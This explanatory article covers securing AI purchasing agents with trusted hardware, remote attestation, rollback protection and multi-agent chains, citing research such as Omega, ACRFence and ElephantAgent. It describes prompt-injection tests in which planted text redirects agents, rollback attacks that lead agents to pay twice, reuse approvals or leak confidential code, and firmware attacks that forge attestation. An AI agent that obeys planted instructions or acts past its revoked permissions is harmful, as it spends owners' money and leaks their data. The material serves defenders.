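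Approval on another device best answers the last two questions. The director would see €480 going to an unfamiliar supplier and could refuse, and an operator who controls only the agent's host cannot forge the director's signature. The phone must calculate the hash from the details it displays. If it accepted both the summary and the hash from a compromised host, the director could unknowingly sign a different order from the one displayed.

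The director still has to judge the order from what the phone shows, and may know little about toner suppliers. Ganesan warns that people who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully. Approving every order would also remove much of the reason for having a purchasing agent, so most routine payments will probably go through unreviewed. For those payments, the signer needs evidence of which program sent the request and whether anyone has altered that program. The evidence has to come from something the operator does not control, such as a processor that measures the program and signs the result.

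## How can protected hardware give an agent an identity that the operator cannot take?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is isolated from the rest of the machine, so an agent running inside one can create a private key that the operator cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement of what software the TEE contains, which lets a remote service confirm where the key is. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use TEEs to protect keys and fingerprint checks, and that cloud companies offer them as *confidential computing*.

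### How does the processor shut the operator out?

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it only when it comes back. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design paper from the company Confidential.ai, explains that a secure part of the processor manages the keys and the hypervisor never has them. An operator can still take a snapshot of the purchasing agent's memory, but the snapshot contains only encrypted data.

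An operator could also tamper with memory without reading it, for example by replacing an encrypted page with an older copy. To prevent this, AMD's processors keep a table of each memory page's owner and block the hypervisor from changing pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine.

The protection covers only the virtual machine. Network cards and disks usually exchange data with it through unprotected memory, so the agent has to encrypt everything it sends or stores. The operator still decides when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off.

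| Platform | What it protects | Main limitation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | a chosen part of a program, called an enclave | little protected memory, and no protection for GPUs |
| Intel TDX | a whole virtual machine | the guest operating system is inside with the agent |
| AMD SEV-SNP | a whole virtual machine, with privilege levels inside it | the same, unless the software uses those levels |
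| Arm CCA | a whole virtual machine, called a realm | needs newer Arm processors |
| Nvidia H100 confidential mode | the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) | needs a processor with its own TEE beside it |

Large language models usually run on a GPU, and the main processor's encryption does not cover the GPU's memory. In confidential mode, the GPU isolates that memory from the host, and the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data that passes between them.

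In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX, its enclave technology, after its Diamond Rapids server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Those processors are due in 2027, and Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. When TDX came out, Intel described it as an additional choice, not a replacement for SGX, SecurityWeek reported.

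The change from SGX to TDX makes it easier to protect a whole agent but harder to keep the protected software small. An SGX enclave can hold just a private key and the code that signs with it. A TDX virtual machine holds the key alongside a complete operating system, and a flaw in that system could expose the key. Forough and colleagues add that TDX offers less help with isolating parts of the software from each other. But they find that running a full agent in SGX is cumbersome, whereas TDX can run existing software with few changes.

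### From measurement to credential

Encrypted memory protects a key only if the owner can tell that the agent is inside it. *Remote attestation* provides that evidence. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties involved.

| Role | Task | In the purchasing agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | produces evidence about itself | the agent's confidential virtual machine |
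| Endorser | vouches for the attester's hardware | AMD, which made the processor |
| Reference value provider | supplies the hashes of approved software | the company's security team |
| Verifier | checks the evidence and issues a result | an attestation service the company trusts |
| Relying party | uses the result to make a decision | the identity provider |

The agent gets its credential as follows. H is a hash function, and the private and public keys are those of the earlier toy signature.

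1. The host loads the agent's software. Before any of it runs, the processor hashes it to get the *measurement*, m = H(software).
2. Inside the protected memory, the agent picks a private key, d = 3, and computes the public key Q = 3·G = (10, 6).
3. The verifier sends a *nonce*, n, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The agent gives the processor H(Q, n) and asks for a report. The processor adds the measurement and its own firmware version, v, and signs the result with its *attestation key*, a, which the host's software cannot read:

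   R = (m, v, H(Q, n)), signature = Sign_a(R)

5. The agent sends the verifier the report, the signature, Q, and the certificates that connect the attestation key to AMD.
6. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature. It then checks that v is recent enough, that H(Q, n) matches the Q it received and the n it sent, and that m and the virtual machine's settings are on the approved list.
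7. If everything passes, the identity provider issues a short-lived credential that names the purchasing agent and contains Q.

The agent chooses what goes into H(Q, n), but only the processor can fill in m. Because one signature covers both, the verifier knows that the private key for Q belongs to software with that measurement. If the agent restarts, it makes a new key pair and repeats the steps. The name in its credential stays the same, and nobody has to store the private key or move it to another machine.

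Some card processors accept only an API key, which the agent cannot create for itself. The company can leave that key with a *key broker*, a service that releases secrets only to software that has passed attestation. The broker picks a one-time secret number, say 4, and computes 4·Q = (0, 11). It encrypts the API key with this point and sends it to the agent together with 4·G = (3, 1). The agent computes 3·(3, 1) = (0, 11) and decrypts the API key. The operator can see (10, 6) and (3, 1) but needs the 3 or the 4 to compute (0, 11) from them. Real systems use much larger numbers and, preferably, a separate key pair for this exchange.

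In C8s, released keys exist only in encrypted memory. They never appear in environment variables or in the secret store of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the evidence. In the *passport model*, the agent sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties. In the *background-check model*, the agent sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits the purchasing agent better because the card processor would not have to handle AMD's report format. It could accept the same kind of key-bound token as before, and the identity provider would issue one only if the agent had passed attestation.

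Either way, the relying party has to trust the verifier. A thief with the verifier's signing key could approve any software on any machine, much as Storm-0558 could sign its own login tokens. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can require the verifier to go through attestation too.

### What goes wrong if the verifier skips a check?

Each check blocks a different way for the operator to get the purchasing agent's credential.

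| Check left out | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| Certificates | invent an attestation key and sign a false report on an ordinary computer |
| Firmware version | run the real agent on outdated firmware and use a known flaw to read d |
| Hash of Q | attach their own public key to the real agent's report |
| Nonce | reuse an old report |
| Measurement | run their own program in a genuine TEE |
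| Settings | start the real agent in a debugging mode that lets the host read its memory |

Leaving out the hash of Q is the easiest mistake to exploit. Suppose the operator has the private key 6 and the public key Q′ = 6·G = (16, 13). The real agent sends Q with a genuine report, and the operator, who carries the agent's network traffic, replaces Q with Q′. If the report does not include a hash of Q, the verifier confirms that an authentic processor is running approved software, and the identity provider issues a credential for the operator's key. If the report includes the hash, the verifier computes H(Q′, n), sees that it differs from the value in the report, and rejects Q′.

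The nonce matters if the private key d has leaked to the operator, for example through a bug in the agent. Without a nonce, the operator could resubmit an old report from any machine and keep getting new credentials for that key. The nonce prevents this by requiring a report made after it arrived. The approved software requests reports only for the key it has just created, so the operator cannot get a new report for the leaked one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists two alternatives from RFC 9334: timestamps from synchronised clocks, and identifiers that a trusted source changes at intervals. Timestamps need a clock that the operator cannot set.

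The firmware check needs regular maintenance because new flaws keep turning up. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists which known flaws affect each processor family. A verifier that rejects outdated machines will sometimes reject the company's own agent until someone, usually the provider in a cloud, installs an update.

These checks compare the agent with an approved list, so anyone who can edit the list can bypass them. If the administrators who run the host also maintain the list, they can alter the agent and add its new measurement, and the verifier will accept the altered agent. The company has to give control of the list, and of the system that builds the agent's software, to people who do not run the host. It also has to approve only software that nobody can log in to, because a root login inside the confidential virtual machine would expose d without changing the measurement.

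Even a verifier that performs every check cannot detect whether the host has started the approved agent twice. The checks also depend on the processor keeping its attestation key secret, and researchers have shown that processors sometimes fail to do so.

### What has to go into the measurement?

A web server's behaviour depends mostly on its code and settings, so a hash of those is good evidence of how it will behave. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model and the text it reads, so an agent can present a valid SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes.

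For the purchasing agent, the measurement has to cover at least six things:

- the program that calls the model and the tools, along with the operating system beneath it
- the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output
- any *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a company trains to adjust a model
- the system prompt
- the tools, including their code and the addresses they connect to
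- the policy that limits what the agent may do

The verifier can combine the six hashes into one composite measurement:

M = H(h_code, h_model, h_adapters, h_prompt, h_tools, h_policy)

A change to any part changes M. If the agent also sends the six separate hashes, the verifier can identify which part changed and could, for example, allow a new prompt but refuse a new model.

The processor hashes only what the host loads at the start, which may be just the firmware. *Layered attestation* covers the rest by having each piece of software hash the next before starting it. The firmware hashes the operating system, which hashes the agent program, which hashes the prompt and the tools. Each new hash h goes into a register that software can add to but not overwrite, changing the register's value from r to H(r, h). A tampered operating system could misreport everything loaded after it, but it could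 not remove its own hash, which the firmware had already recorded.

These measurements describe the agent when it started. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in a TEE can still silently acquire new tools later. The measured program therefore has to refuse any tool that is not on the measured list. The verifier can rely on this refusal because the measurement includes the code that enforces it.

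A model on another company's servers is harder to verify. The purchasing agent can measure the address and the model name it sends, but not the weights that produce the answer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes hosted models as usually running without a TEE, and suggests rerunning recorded inputs to check whether the declared model gives the same outputs. A mathematical proof that the right model ran would be stronger but requires far more computation. If the agent's company can get the weights, the simplest solution is to run the model on a confidential GPU beside the agent.

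An approved list cannot include the supplier's emails and the company's budgets because they change with every task. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead presents AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's actions fit the job that somebody authorised. For the purchasing agent, this could mean checking that, when told to buy toner, it reads toner contracts and does not open the payroll folder.

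Covering more of the agent also means more approvals. If the company rewrites the prompt every week, M changes each time, and the agent cannot get a credential until the security team approves the new value. C8s handles software updates with a signed list of permitted container images, so the company can add a version without changing the machines that enforce the list.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

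Bodea, Misono and colleagues built Omega, the most complete published system of this kind, and describe it in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Omega runs on AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100.

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and wasteful. In tests, a confidential machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. AMD's technology also limits each server to about 500 confidential machines. In a simulation of 10,000 agents handling about a million requests on 64 servers, with a separate confidential machine for each agent, the median wait before an agent could start work was 1.8 seconds, but one request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds.

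Omega puts many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to isolate them from the software that supervises them.

| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | a small monitor that measures everything loaded after it |
| 1 | the platform that starts agents, carries their messages and enforces policy |
| 2 (lowest) | the agents and the program that runs the language model |

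Software at level 2 cannot access memory belonging to the higher levels. All agents share level 2, so the platform keeps them apart by giving each one its own view of memory. The agents have no network access and must send every message through the platform. The monitor also contains the virtual TPM that records the measurements, so the cloud provider does not control the TPM.

#### Attesting only what has changed

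Hashing a large model takes time, and the model rarely changes between requests. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call *differential attestation*.

1. On first use, the user sends a nonce and gets a report on the platform. It includes a hash of the GPU's own attestation report and of a new public key, which the user then uses to set up an encrypted connection.
2. The first time somebody runs an agent, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and stores the hashes in protected memory.
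3. For each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and a new nonce in a short report, which it returns with the answer.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and each input-output pair about 0.2 seconds. Repeating all four steps for each of 30 requests would take nearly 13 minutes. Using the stored hashes reduces the total to about 32 seconds.

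Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with an automated prover, assuming an attacker who can read, change and drop any message on the network. They proved that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system that computed the reported result. The proof assumes that the processor's and the GPU's own reports are sound.

#### Policy outside the agent's reach

An owner writes Omega's policies as conditions on tool calls. One for the purchasing agent could look like this:

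allow :- endpointIs("card-processor") ∧ functionIs("charge_card") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 500) ∧ le(numCalls("charge_card"), 1)

The sign ∧ means "and", and *le* means "less than or equal to". The rule lets the agent call the card processor's charge tool once, for at most €500. The platform evaluates the rule at level 1, so a hijacked model or an altered agent program cannot skip it. Another condition, *userAllows*, makes the platform ask the user first.

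Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five kinds of attack that plant instructions in what the agent reads, for example telling it to buy two guitars when the user asked for one. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time without a policy and never with one. This mainly shows that the enforcement works, because they wrote each policy with the attack in mind and used imitation tools. In one of the five groups, the success rate of zero also assumes that the user refuses the malicious action when asked. Even when a policy blocked the attack, the agent did not always complete the user's task. The best of three models chose the right tool call 99% of the time in normal conditions, 71% with malicious text present, and 81% when Omega also enforced a policy.

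#### What does the protection cost?

Starting an agent in Omega took about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than starting a separate confidential machine. Omega also used about a tenth of the memory. Each turn of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but on average 7% more than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than with containers. The ordinary machines and containers had an advantage because they used a GPU with its confidential mode switched off.

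The GPU's output rate fell by less than 3% in confidential mode, although the wait for the first word of an answer rose from about 23 to 31 milliseconds. Forough and colleagues cite tests on Intel TDX and the H100 that found a 4% to 8% loss of speed, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once. Encrypted computation, by comparison, multiplies the work by at least 100. Disk access slows more than the GPU does. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, a confidential virtual machine completed 28% fewer random reads per second than an ordinary one.

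Bodea and colleagues measured these figures on a prototype without Omega's main internal defence, the separation by privilege level, which they had not yet built. The tests also left out the measured start-up. The team timed a switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimate that the switches would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested whether the finished separation keeps a malicious agent away from the platform.

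Bodea and colleagues also assume that Omega's processor and GPU work as their makers intend, that the registry supplying agents and models is trustworthy, and that a component that passes its check will keep behaving as it did when it was approved. They do not try to defend against physical attacks, side channels or an operator who switches the system off.

### What if one agent relies on another?

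When the purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote, the two agents can verify each other before exchanging anything confidential. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system in which agents in Intel and AMD TEEs on different clouds attest to each other. CrossGuard keeps the records on a blockchain so that the clouds need no shared authority.

The purchasing agent still has no information about the warehouse agent. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, too, the configuration check applies only to the first agent, not to agents that the request reaches later.

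Birkholz and colleagues describe a possible model for this, the *composite device*. In a large network router, for example, each circuit board produces its own evidence, and a main board collects it all and passes it to the verifier. The supplier's agent could similarly include a hash of the warehouse agent's report in its own, as Omega does with the GPU's report.

Unlike a router, which has one owner and a fixed set of boards, a chain of agents forms during the task and may involve several companies. The purchasing agent's verifier would need approved measurements for software that other companies write and update, and those companies may not want to reveal what they run. Every report also has to be fresh, so if each link took as long as Omega's platform attestation, a chain of three agents would spend about 25 seconds on attestation before doing any work.

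Alternatively, each agent can check only the next one. If the supplier's agent contains code that refuses unapproved partners, its measurement covers that code, so the purchasing agent can rely on the supplier's agent to vet the warehouse agent. However, the purchasing agent then depends on the supplier's criteria for approving partners.

Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. They also identify a difficulty that better protocols would not remove, because the finance director's intention passes along the chain as ordinary language. Even if a complete set of reports proved which code ran at every step, the supplier's agent might shorten "toner for at most €500, delivered by Friday" to "toner, urgent", and every report would still be valid. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes attaching an attestation result to the record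 of each action, along with the action's authorisation and outcome. A reviewer could then at least find the step at which the €500 limit disappeared.

### What can a company buy in 2026?

Confidential virtual machines are an ordinary commercial product. Intel has included TDX in its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba were among the first cloud companies to announce it, often as a simple setting. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 IDC survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 75% said their organisations were adopting confidential computing, with 18% using it in production and 57% testing it. The survey covered all uses, so it does not show how many agents run this way.

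Companies that use Kubernetes can put each group of containers in its own small protected virtual machine with Confidential Containers, or protect a whole cluster with Edgeless Systems' Constellation. C8s also works with the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the provider runs the software that assigns work to machines and the customer cannot attest it. That software can assign any container to a machine, but the machine runs only those on the signed list. C8s still relies on the data centre not to tamper physically with the processors. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, the data centre and the hypervisor often belong to the same company, so the customer has to trust that company as the data centre's operator while distrusting it as the hypervisor's.

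Early designs connect the processor to the GPU by copying data through an encrypted buffer in ordinary memory. TDX Connect, which Intel supports in its Xeon 6 processors, is meant to let the two exchange protected data directly, and Nvidia planned to support the same method on its Blackwell GPUs.

In *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, written for the Confidential Computing Consortium, Martinez says that the hardware is available and the deployment tools are maturing, but that companies still need vendor-neutral guidance on how to combine them. Forough and colleagues are more cautious, considering several of the parts mature enough for targeted use but finding no widely established framework that joins them into a complete system for agents.

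One obstacle is that every manufacturer has its own report format. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future*, the group has asked the British government to help standardise reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia. It also wants the US government to define assurance levels, so that an AI provider could credibly show that it is technically unable to see its customers' data.

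A company can protect its purchasing agent without waiting for those standards, because it can choose its own identity provider, verifier and key broker. The card processor would still accept the same tokens or API key, including from anyone else who had them, so the company would have to revoke every older copy of the API key and every credential it had issued without attestation.

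## Can the host run two copies of an agent or return it to an earlier state?

An attestation report identifies a program, and the host can start the same program repeatedly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's measurement leaves out the random keys of each launch, so the same image always gives the same value. If the operator launches the purchasing agent's image twice, both instances pass the verifier's checks. The agent's saved data has a similar weakness, because a file that the agent encrypted last week is still genuine this week, even if it is out of date.

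The operator can *copy* an agent, running two live instances under one identity. The operator can also *roll back* the agent by stopping it and restarting it from an earlier saved state, so that it has no record of what it has done since. Neither attack requires reading the agent's key or changing its program. Trusted execution environments do not guarantee that a program resumes in the state it was in before an interruption, a property that *Chimera* (2026) calls *state continuity*.

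### What can the host copy?

The host cannot copy a running agent along with its memory, because AMD's processors give each confidential virtual machine its own random encryption key, even when two machines start from identical images. The page checks described earlier also stop the host from restoring old data, unless somebody tampers with the memory hardware.

The host can still copy the program and its stored data. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SGX enclave encrypts its files with a key that depends on the processor and the program, so every copy of the program on that processor can read them. Intel acknowledges that it has no way to tell the copies apart. Copies of a confidential virtual machine could even run on different computers if a key broker releases the disk's key to any machine with the approved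 measurement.

AMD's attestation reports contain a short-lived identifier for each virtual machine (Glaze, 2025, *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*). A verifier that records this identifier can distinguish two launches, but can't use it to determine whether the earlier instance has stopped or how old the newer instance's disk is.

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX designs and found that an attacker could exploit 14 of them by running copies. Three of the 14 were protected against rollback, and seven stored nothing on disk, so there was nothing to roll back. A company that has defended against one of these attacks may still be exposed to the other.

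### Spending the same budget again

Suppose the finance director gives the purchasing agent a budget of $1,000, and the agent keeps its own tally in an encrypted file.

1. The host stops the agent and copies its disk, on which the tally is $0.
2. The host restarts the agent, which spends $1,000 and updates the tally.
3. The host stops the agent again and puts back the old disk.
4. The agent restarts, passes attestation, gets a new credential and reads a tally of $0.

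An agent restored k times can spend up to (k + 1) × $1,000, so nine restorations are enough to spend $10,000. Each start took about 18 seconds in the Omega tests, and at that rate nine restarts take less than three minutes. The host could also launch ten copies from the same disk and let each spend $1,000.

Every signature is valid because the real agent made it. The verifier's nonce proves that the attestation report is new but doesn't show how old the disk is.

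The operator cannot tell the agent what to buy, but rolling the agent back also erases its record of finished work. The toner order is back on the agent's list, so the agent will probably place it again unless it first checks with the supplier or the card processor. A supplier working with the operator could sell the agent the same toner ten times.

An agent cannot detect by itself that the host has restarted it with an older copy of its disk. While it is running, it can compare what it reads from disk with hashes in its protected memory, but a restart clears that memory. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rollbaccine* that the restarted program cannot distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash.

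### Approvals that come back

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe the same problem with a one-time approval. An employee asks an agent to delete a customer's data, and a manager approves with a single-use token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still has the token and no record of having used it. In their tests, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token both times, while a service that kept a list of used tokens refused every reuse.

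Even an outsider may be able to cause a harmful restoration. Zheng and colleagues had an agent pay $500 through a simulated bank, using a random reference number so that the bank could recognise a repeated request. A service controlled by the payee then crashed the agent, and the agent's software automatically restored it to a point before the payment. The language model wrote a new request with a new reference number, whereas an ordinary program would have resent the original, so the bank paid again. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. The researchers tested only one model, but they found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

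Rollback can also bring back a permission that the owner has revoked. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a memory file that approved an outside company's review service. They updated the file to forbid sending confidential code to that service, then restored the old version. The agent sent confidential code to the service in all ten trials.

Five existing defences did little better, and the code still leaked in seven to ten out of ten trials. One of them signs every entry in the agent's memory, but the old entries also had valid signatures. The model's caution didn't help because the restored file contained nothing malicious.

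### A record that the host cannot turn back

The usual remedy is a *monotonic counter*, a number that anyone with access can increase but nobody can decrease. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how a program uses one. Each time the program saves its state, it increases the counter and signs a hash of the state together with the new value, c:

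seal = Sign(H(state), c)

When the agent restarts, it accepts a saved state only if the counter value stored with that state equals the counter's current value. If a purchasing agent saved its $0 tally when the counter was at 41 and its $1,000 tally when it was at 42, the counter is now at 42, so the agent rejects the older file.

Early SGX processors offered such counters, but they were slow and wore out. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds for each increase and 60 to 140 milliseconds for each reading. The memory that held the counters became unusable after about 1.05 million writes, so a program updating a counter every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in three days. Removing the main board's battery deleted all the counters.

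These speeds would be a serious problem for a database but hardly matter for a purchasing agent, which may wait several seconds for each answer from its model. An agent that makes 20 payments a day and updates the counter once for each would take more than 140 years to reach 1.05 million writes.

The greater difficulty is that the counters are mostly unavailable. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, the company removed support for them on Linux, and some cloud providers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) instead. Burke and colleagues note that Intel TDX and AMD SEV have no trusted counters. A virtual TPM is a poor substitute here because the cloud provider could roll it back along with the agent.

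#### Other machines as witnesses

ROTE stores the counter in the protected memory of several machines. Before an enclave accepts a new state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the latest value. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines to tolerate f compromised machines and u unreachable ones. To tolerate one of each, it needs four, and three must confirm every update. Any two sets of three machines out of four have at least two in common, so at least one honest machine that saw the last update will take part in the next check.

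An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but hundreds of milliseconds when the machines are far apart. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every machine in the group. An operator who owns all four machines could do that, so the purchasing agent's company should have someone else control some of them.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) uses a ledger that programs can add entries to but not remove them from. Small programs called *endorsers* keep the hash of the latest entry in protected memory and have no function for returning to an earlier one. When the purchasing agent restarts, it sends a nonce, and a majority of the endorsers must sign the nonce together with the latest entry. If the endorsers' processors are sound, a cloud provider running the whole service cannot forge an answer, though it can still refuse to give one.

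Nimble also limits the damage from copying. Each new entry must state its position, so if two copies of the agent try to write entry 42, only one succeeds. The other has to read the latest entry before it can continue, and finds that the money has been spent, so the two copies share one budget of $1,000. This works only if the agent records each payment before sending it. If it crashes between the two steps, it has to ask the card processor whether the payment went through.

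Both systems require changes to the agent's software. Rollbaccine avoids this by copying everything the program writes to disk onto a second protected machine, from which it can restore lost data. The agent must still make sure its tally has reached the disk before it pays. Otherwise the operator can crash it after the payment but before the tally is saved, and the payment will go uncounted even though nothing was rolled back.

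Jin and colleagues applied the ledger idea to an agent's memory. Before each round of planning, their system hashes the agent's memory and the descriptions of its tools, and compares the result with the latest entry in a ledger kept by several TEEs. The system blocked the restored memory file in all ten trials. Coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer, excluding variation in the model's speed.

| Where the latest record is | Published cost | What the owner has to trust |
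|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counter | 80–250 ms per increase | the processor and a memory chip on the main board |
| ROTE | 1–2 ms on a local network | that nobody resets the whole group |
| Nimble | under 3.2 ms, or 30 ms for writes to Azure's storage | the endorsers' processors |
| Rollbaccine | up to 19% in most tests, but a 71% drop in throughput for a mail server | the processors of both machines |
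| ElephantAgent | 2–7% more time per task | the processors of the ledger's machines |

### One live instance at a time

If the agent generates a new private key every time it starts, as in the attestation steps above, each key identifies one instance, whereas copies that load a saved key share it. Even with new keys, the identity provider has to limit how many it accepts, because each copy can pass attestation and request its own credential.

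The provider could allow each agent one live credential and wait for it to expire before issuing the next. With five-minute credentials, this would delay the agent by up to five minutes after a crash. If the provider didn't wait, the host could disconnect the first copy, get a credential for the second, and then reconnect the first while its credential was still valid. Allowing only one live credential prevents simultaneous copies but not rollback, because the newest instance may have loaded an old disk.

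A relying party can also look for signs of copying. In Ganesan's design, for example, each signature contains a counter that must always increase. Two copies that start with the same key and counter value will eventually send the same number.

If the card processor keeps the tally, the agent's saved state matters much less. The processor adds up the payments made under the director's mandate and refuses any that would take the total above $1,000, whichever copy of the agent sends them and whatever that copy's tally shows. The company then has to trust only the processor, which already handles its money. But if the agent can pay through three processors, each sees only the payments it handles, so the company has to divide the budget among them or have them check a shared record.

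Some restrictions have no relying party to enforce them. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the outside review service had no reason to refuse the confidential code. The rule existed only in the agent's memory, so preserving it would have required protecting that memory.

### When is it still the same agent?

A company has good reasons to do most of what a hostile host does. The company restarts agents after crashes, moves them to other machines, runs extra copies at busy times and restores earlier versions when something breaks. A rule against ever copying or restoring the purchasing agent would make it very hard to maintain.

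The card processor needs to check whether the agent still acts under the same mandate and whether its spending record is unbroken. The agent's key, machine and model can all change without affecting the mandate or the record.

| Event | Measurement | Instance key | Record of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | same | new | continues |
| Move to another machine | same | new | moves with the agent |
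| Model update | new | new | continues |
| Approved restoration | same, unless the software also goes back | new | continues, although the agent's memory goes back |
| Extra copy | same | one for each copy | shared or divided |

Moving an agent is risky because a hardware counter stays behind with the old machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a migration method that transfers the counter's value with the agent's state and stops if the new machine does not load the value correctly. The old instance also has to stop, or the move creates a copy. In Ganesan's design, an agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud receives a new credential, and its old key stays on the laptop.

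A model update raises a different problem, because SGX can tie stored data either to the exact program or to its developer. If the company ties the tally to the exact program, the updated agent cannot read it. If the company ties it to the developer, the updated agent can read it, but so can an old version with a known flaw, which the host could reinstall. The company can prevent this by keeping a record of the oldest version it still permits, stored where the host cannot roll it back.

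Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make it safer. When a malicious web page has planted instructions in the agent's memory, the best response may be to return to a version from before the attack. Jin and colleagues' system did this successfully in every trial. The restoration should reset the agent's memory but keep the records of its spending, used approvals and revoked permissions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that restoring an agent must never widen its authority. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any way to roll an agent back.

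Restoring only part of an agent's state also causes problems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack on an agent called Hermes in which a rollback restores a malicious version of some files but keeps the result of a security check on a clean version. The agent then releases the malicious files as if they had passed. The result of a check therefore has to identify the exact files it applies to, for example by including a hash of them.

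Burke and colleagues propose requiring permission for each restoration and recording it in a log. Their system, Rebound, also ties the list of permitted versions to the latest state, so that a hostile host can't show the administrator an old list that still includes a version the company has withdrawn. In tests on software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and under 5% to complex ones. For the purchasing agent, the company should approve restorations, not whoever runs the machine, since an operator who can approve them can reset the budget at will.

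## Does the protected hardware hold against the people who run it?

The purchasing agent's private key is safe inside a trusted execution environment only while the operator cannot read protected memory. The agent's credential can be trusted only if the processor accurately reports which software it loaded. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers defeated both protections on current server processors in laboratory tests. Several of the attacks require only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to protect against. Others require someone to open the server and install a small circuit board.

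### What can the operator do with software alone?

AMD's chips include a security processor that runs only AMD's own firmware. When the server switches on its protected mode, this processor fills in the table of page owners described earlier. From then on, the hypervisor can't change a protected machine's pages or the table itself, which also has entries for the pages that store it.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found a way to stop those entries from arriving. The BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, sets up the routes by which parts of an AMD chip reach memory and plug-in devices. AMD does not trust the BIOS, since a cloud provider can change it, so the security processor is supposed to check the result. Two faults undermined this:

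- The security processor did not check that the BIOS had locked the routes, so the hypervisor could change them later.
- When the security processor wrote to memory, the chip applied the routing rules for devices before the rules for memory.

Together, these faults let the hypervisor send the security processor's writes to an address where nothing received them. Protected mode started without an error, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put in it. The hypervisor could then overwrite any page of a protected machine, although its memory stayed encrypted.

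To read it, the researchers used AMD's debugging mode, in which the security processor decrypts a virtual machine's memory for the hypervisor on request. The switch for this mode is on an encrypted page of settings. The attestation report shows its position, so the researchers changed it after attestation. They couldn't choose the new value, because they didn't have the encryption key. Overwriting the switch with arbitrary data gave a random value after decryption, which turned debugging on half the time. The expected number of tries is

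1·½ + 2·¼ + 3·⅛ + … = 2.

Over 1,006 runs, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 tries on average to succeed, and a run took about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed tries. An operator could wait until the purchasing agent had its credential, then switch on debugging and read the private key, d = 3.

The same page of settings holds the measurement. The researchers started a harmless virtual machine, saved its encrypted measurement, and wrote it over the measurement of a malicious one. The security processor then signed a report that described the malicious machine as the harmless one. This worked every time, so an operator could run their own program under the purchasing agent's measurement and get a credential in the agent's name.

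The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest server generation, because they had no suitable board for older ones. Their attack needs a modified BIOS. Cloud companies stop customers from installing one on rented machines, but they often design their own boards and can install one themselves.

#### Who installs the fix?

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes from November and December 2025 and gives the flaw a severity of 5.9 out of 10. That score counts only the loss of integrity, although Schlüter and colleagues also used the flaw to read protected memory.

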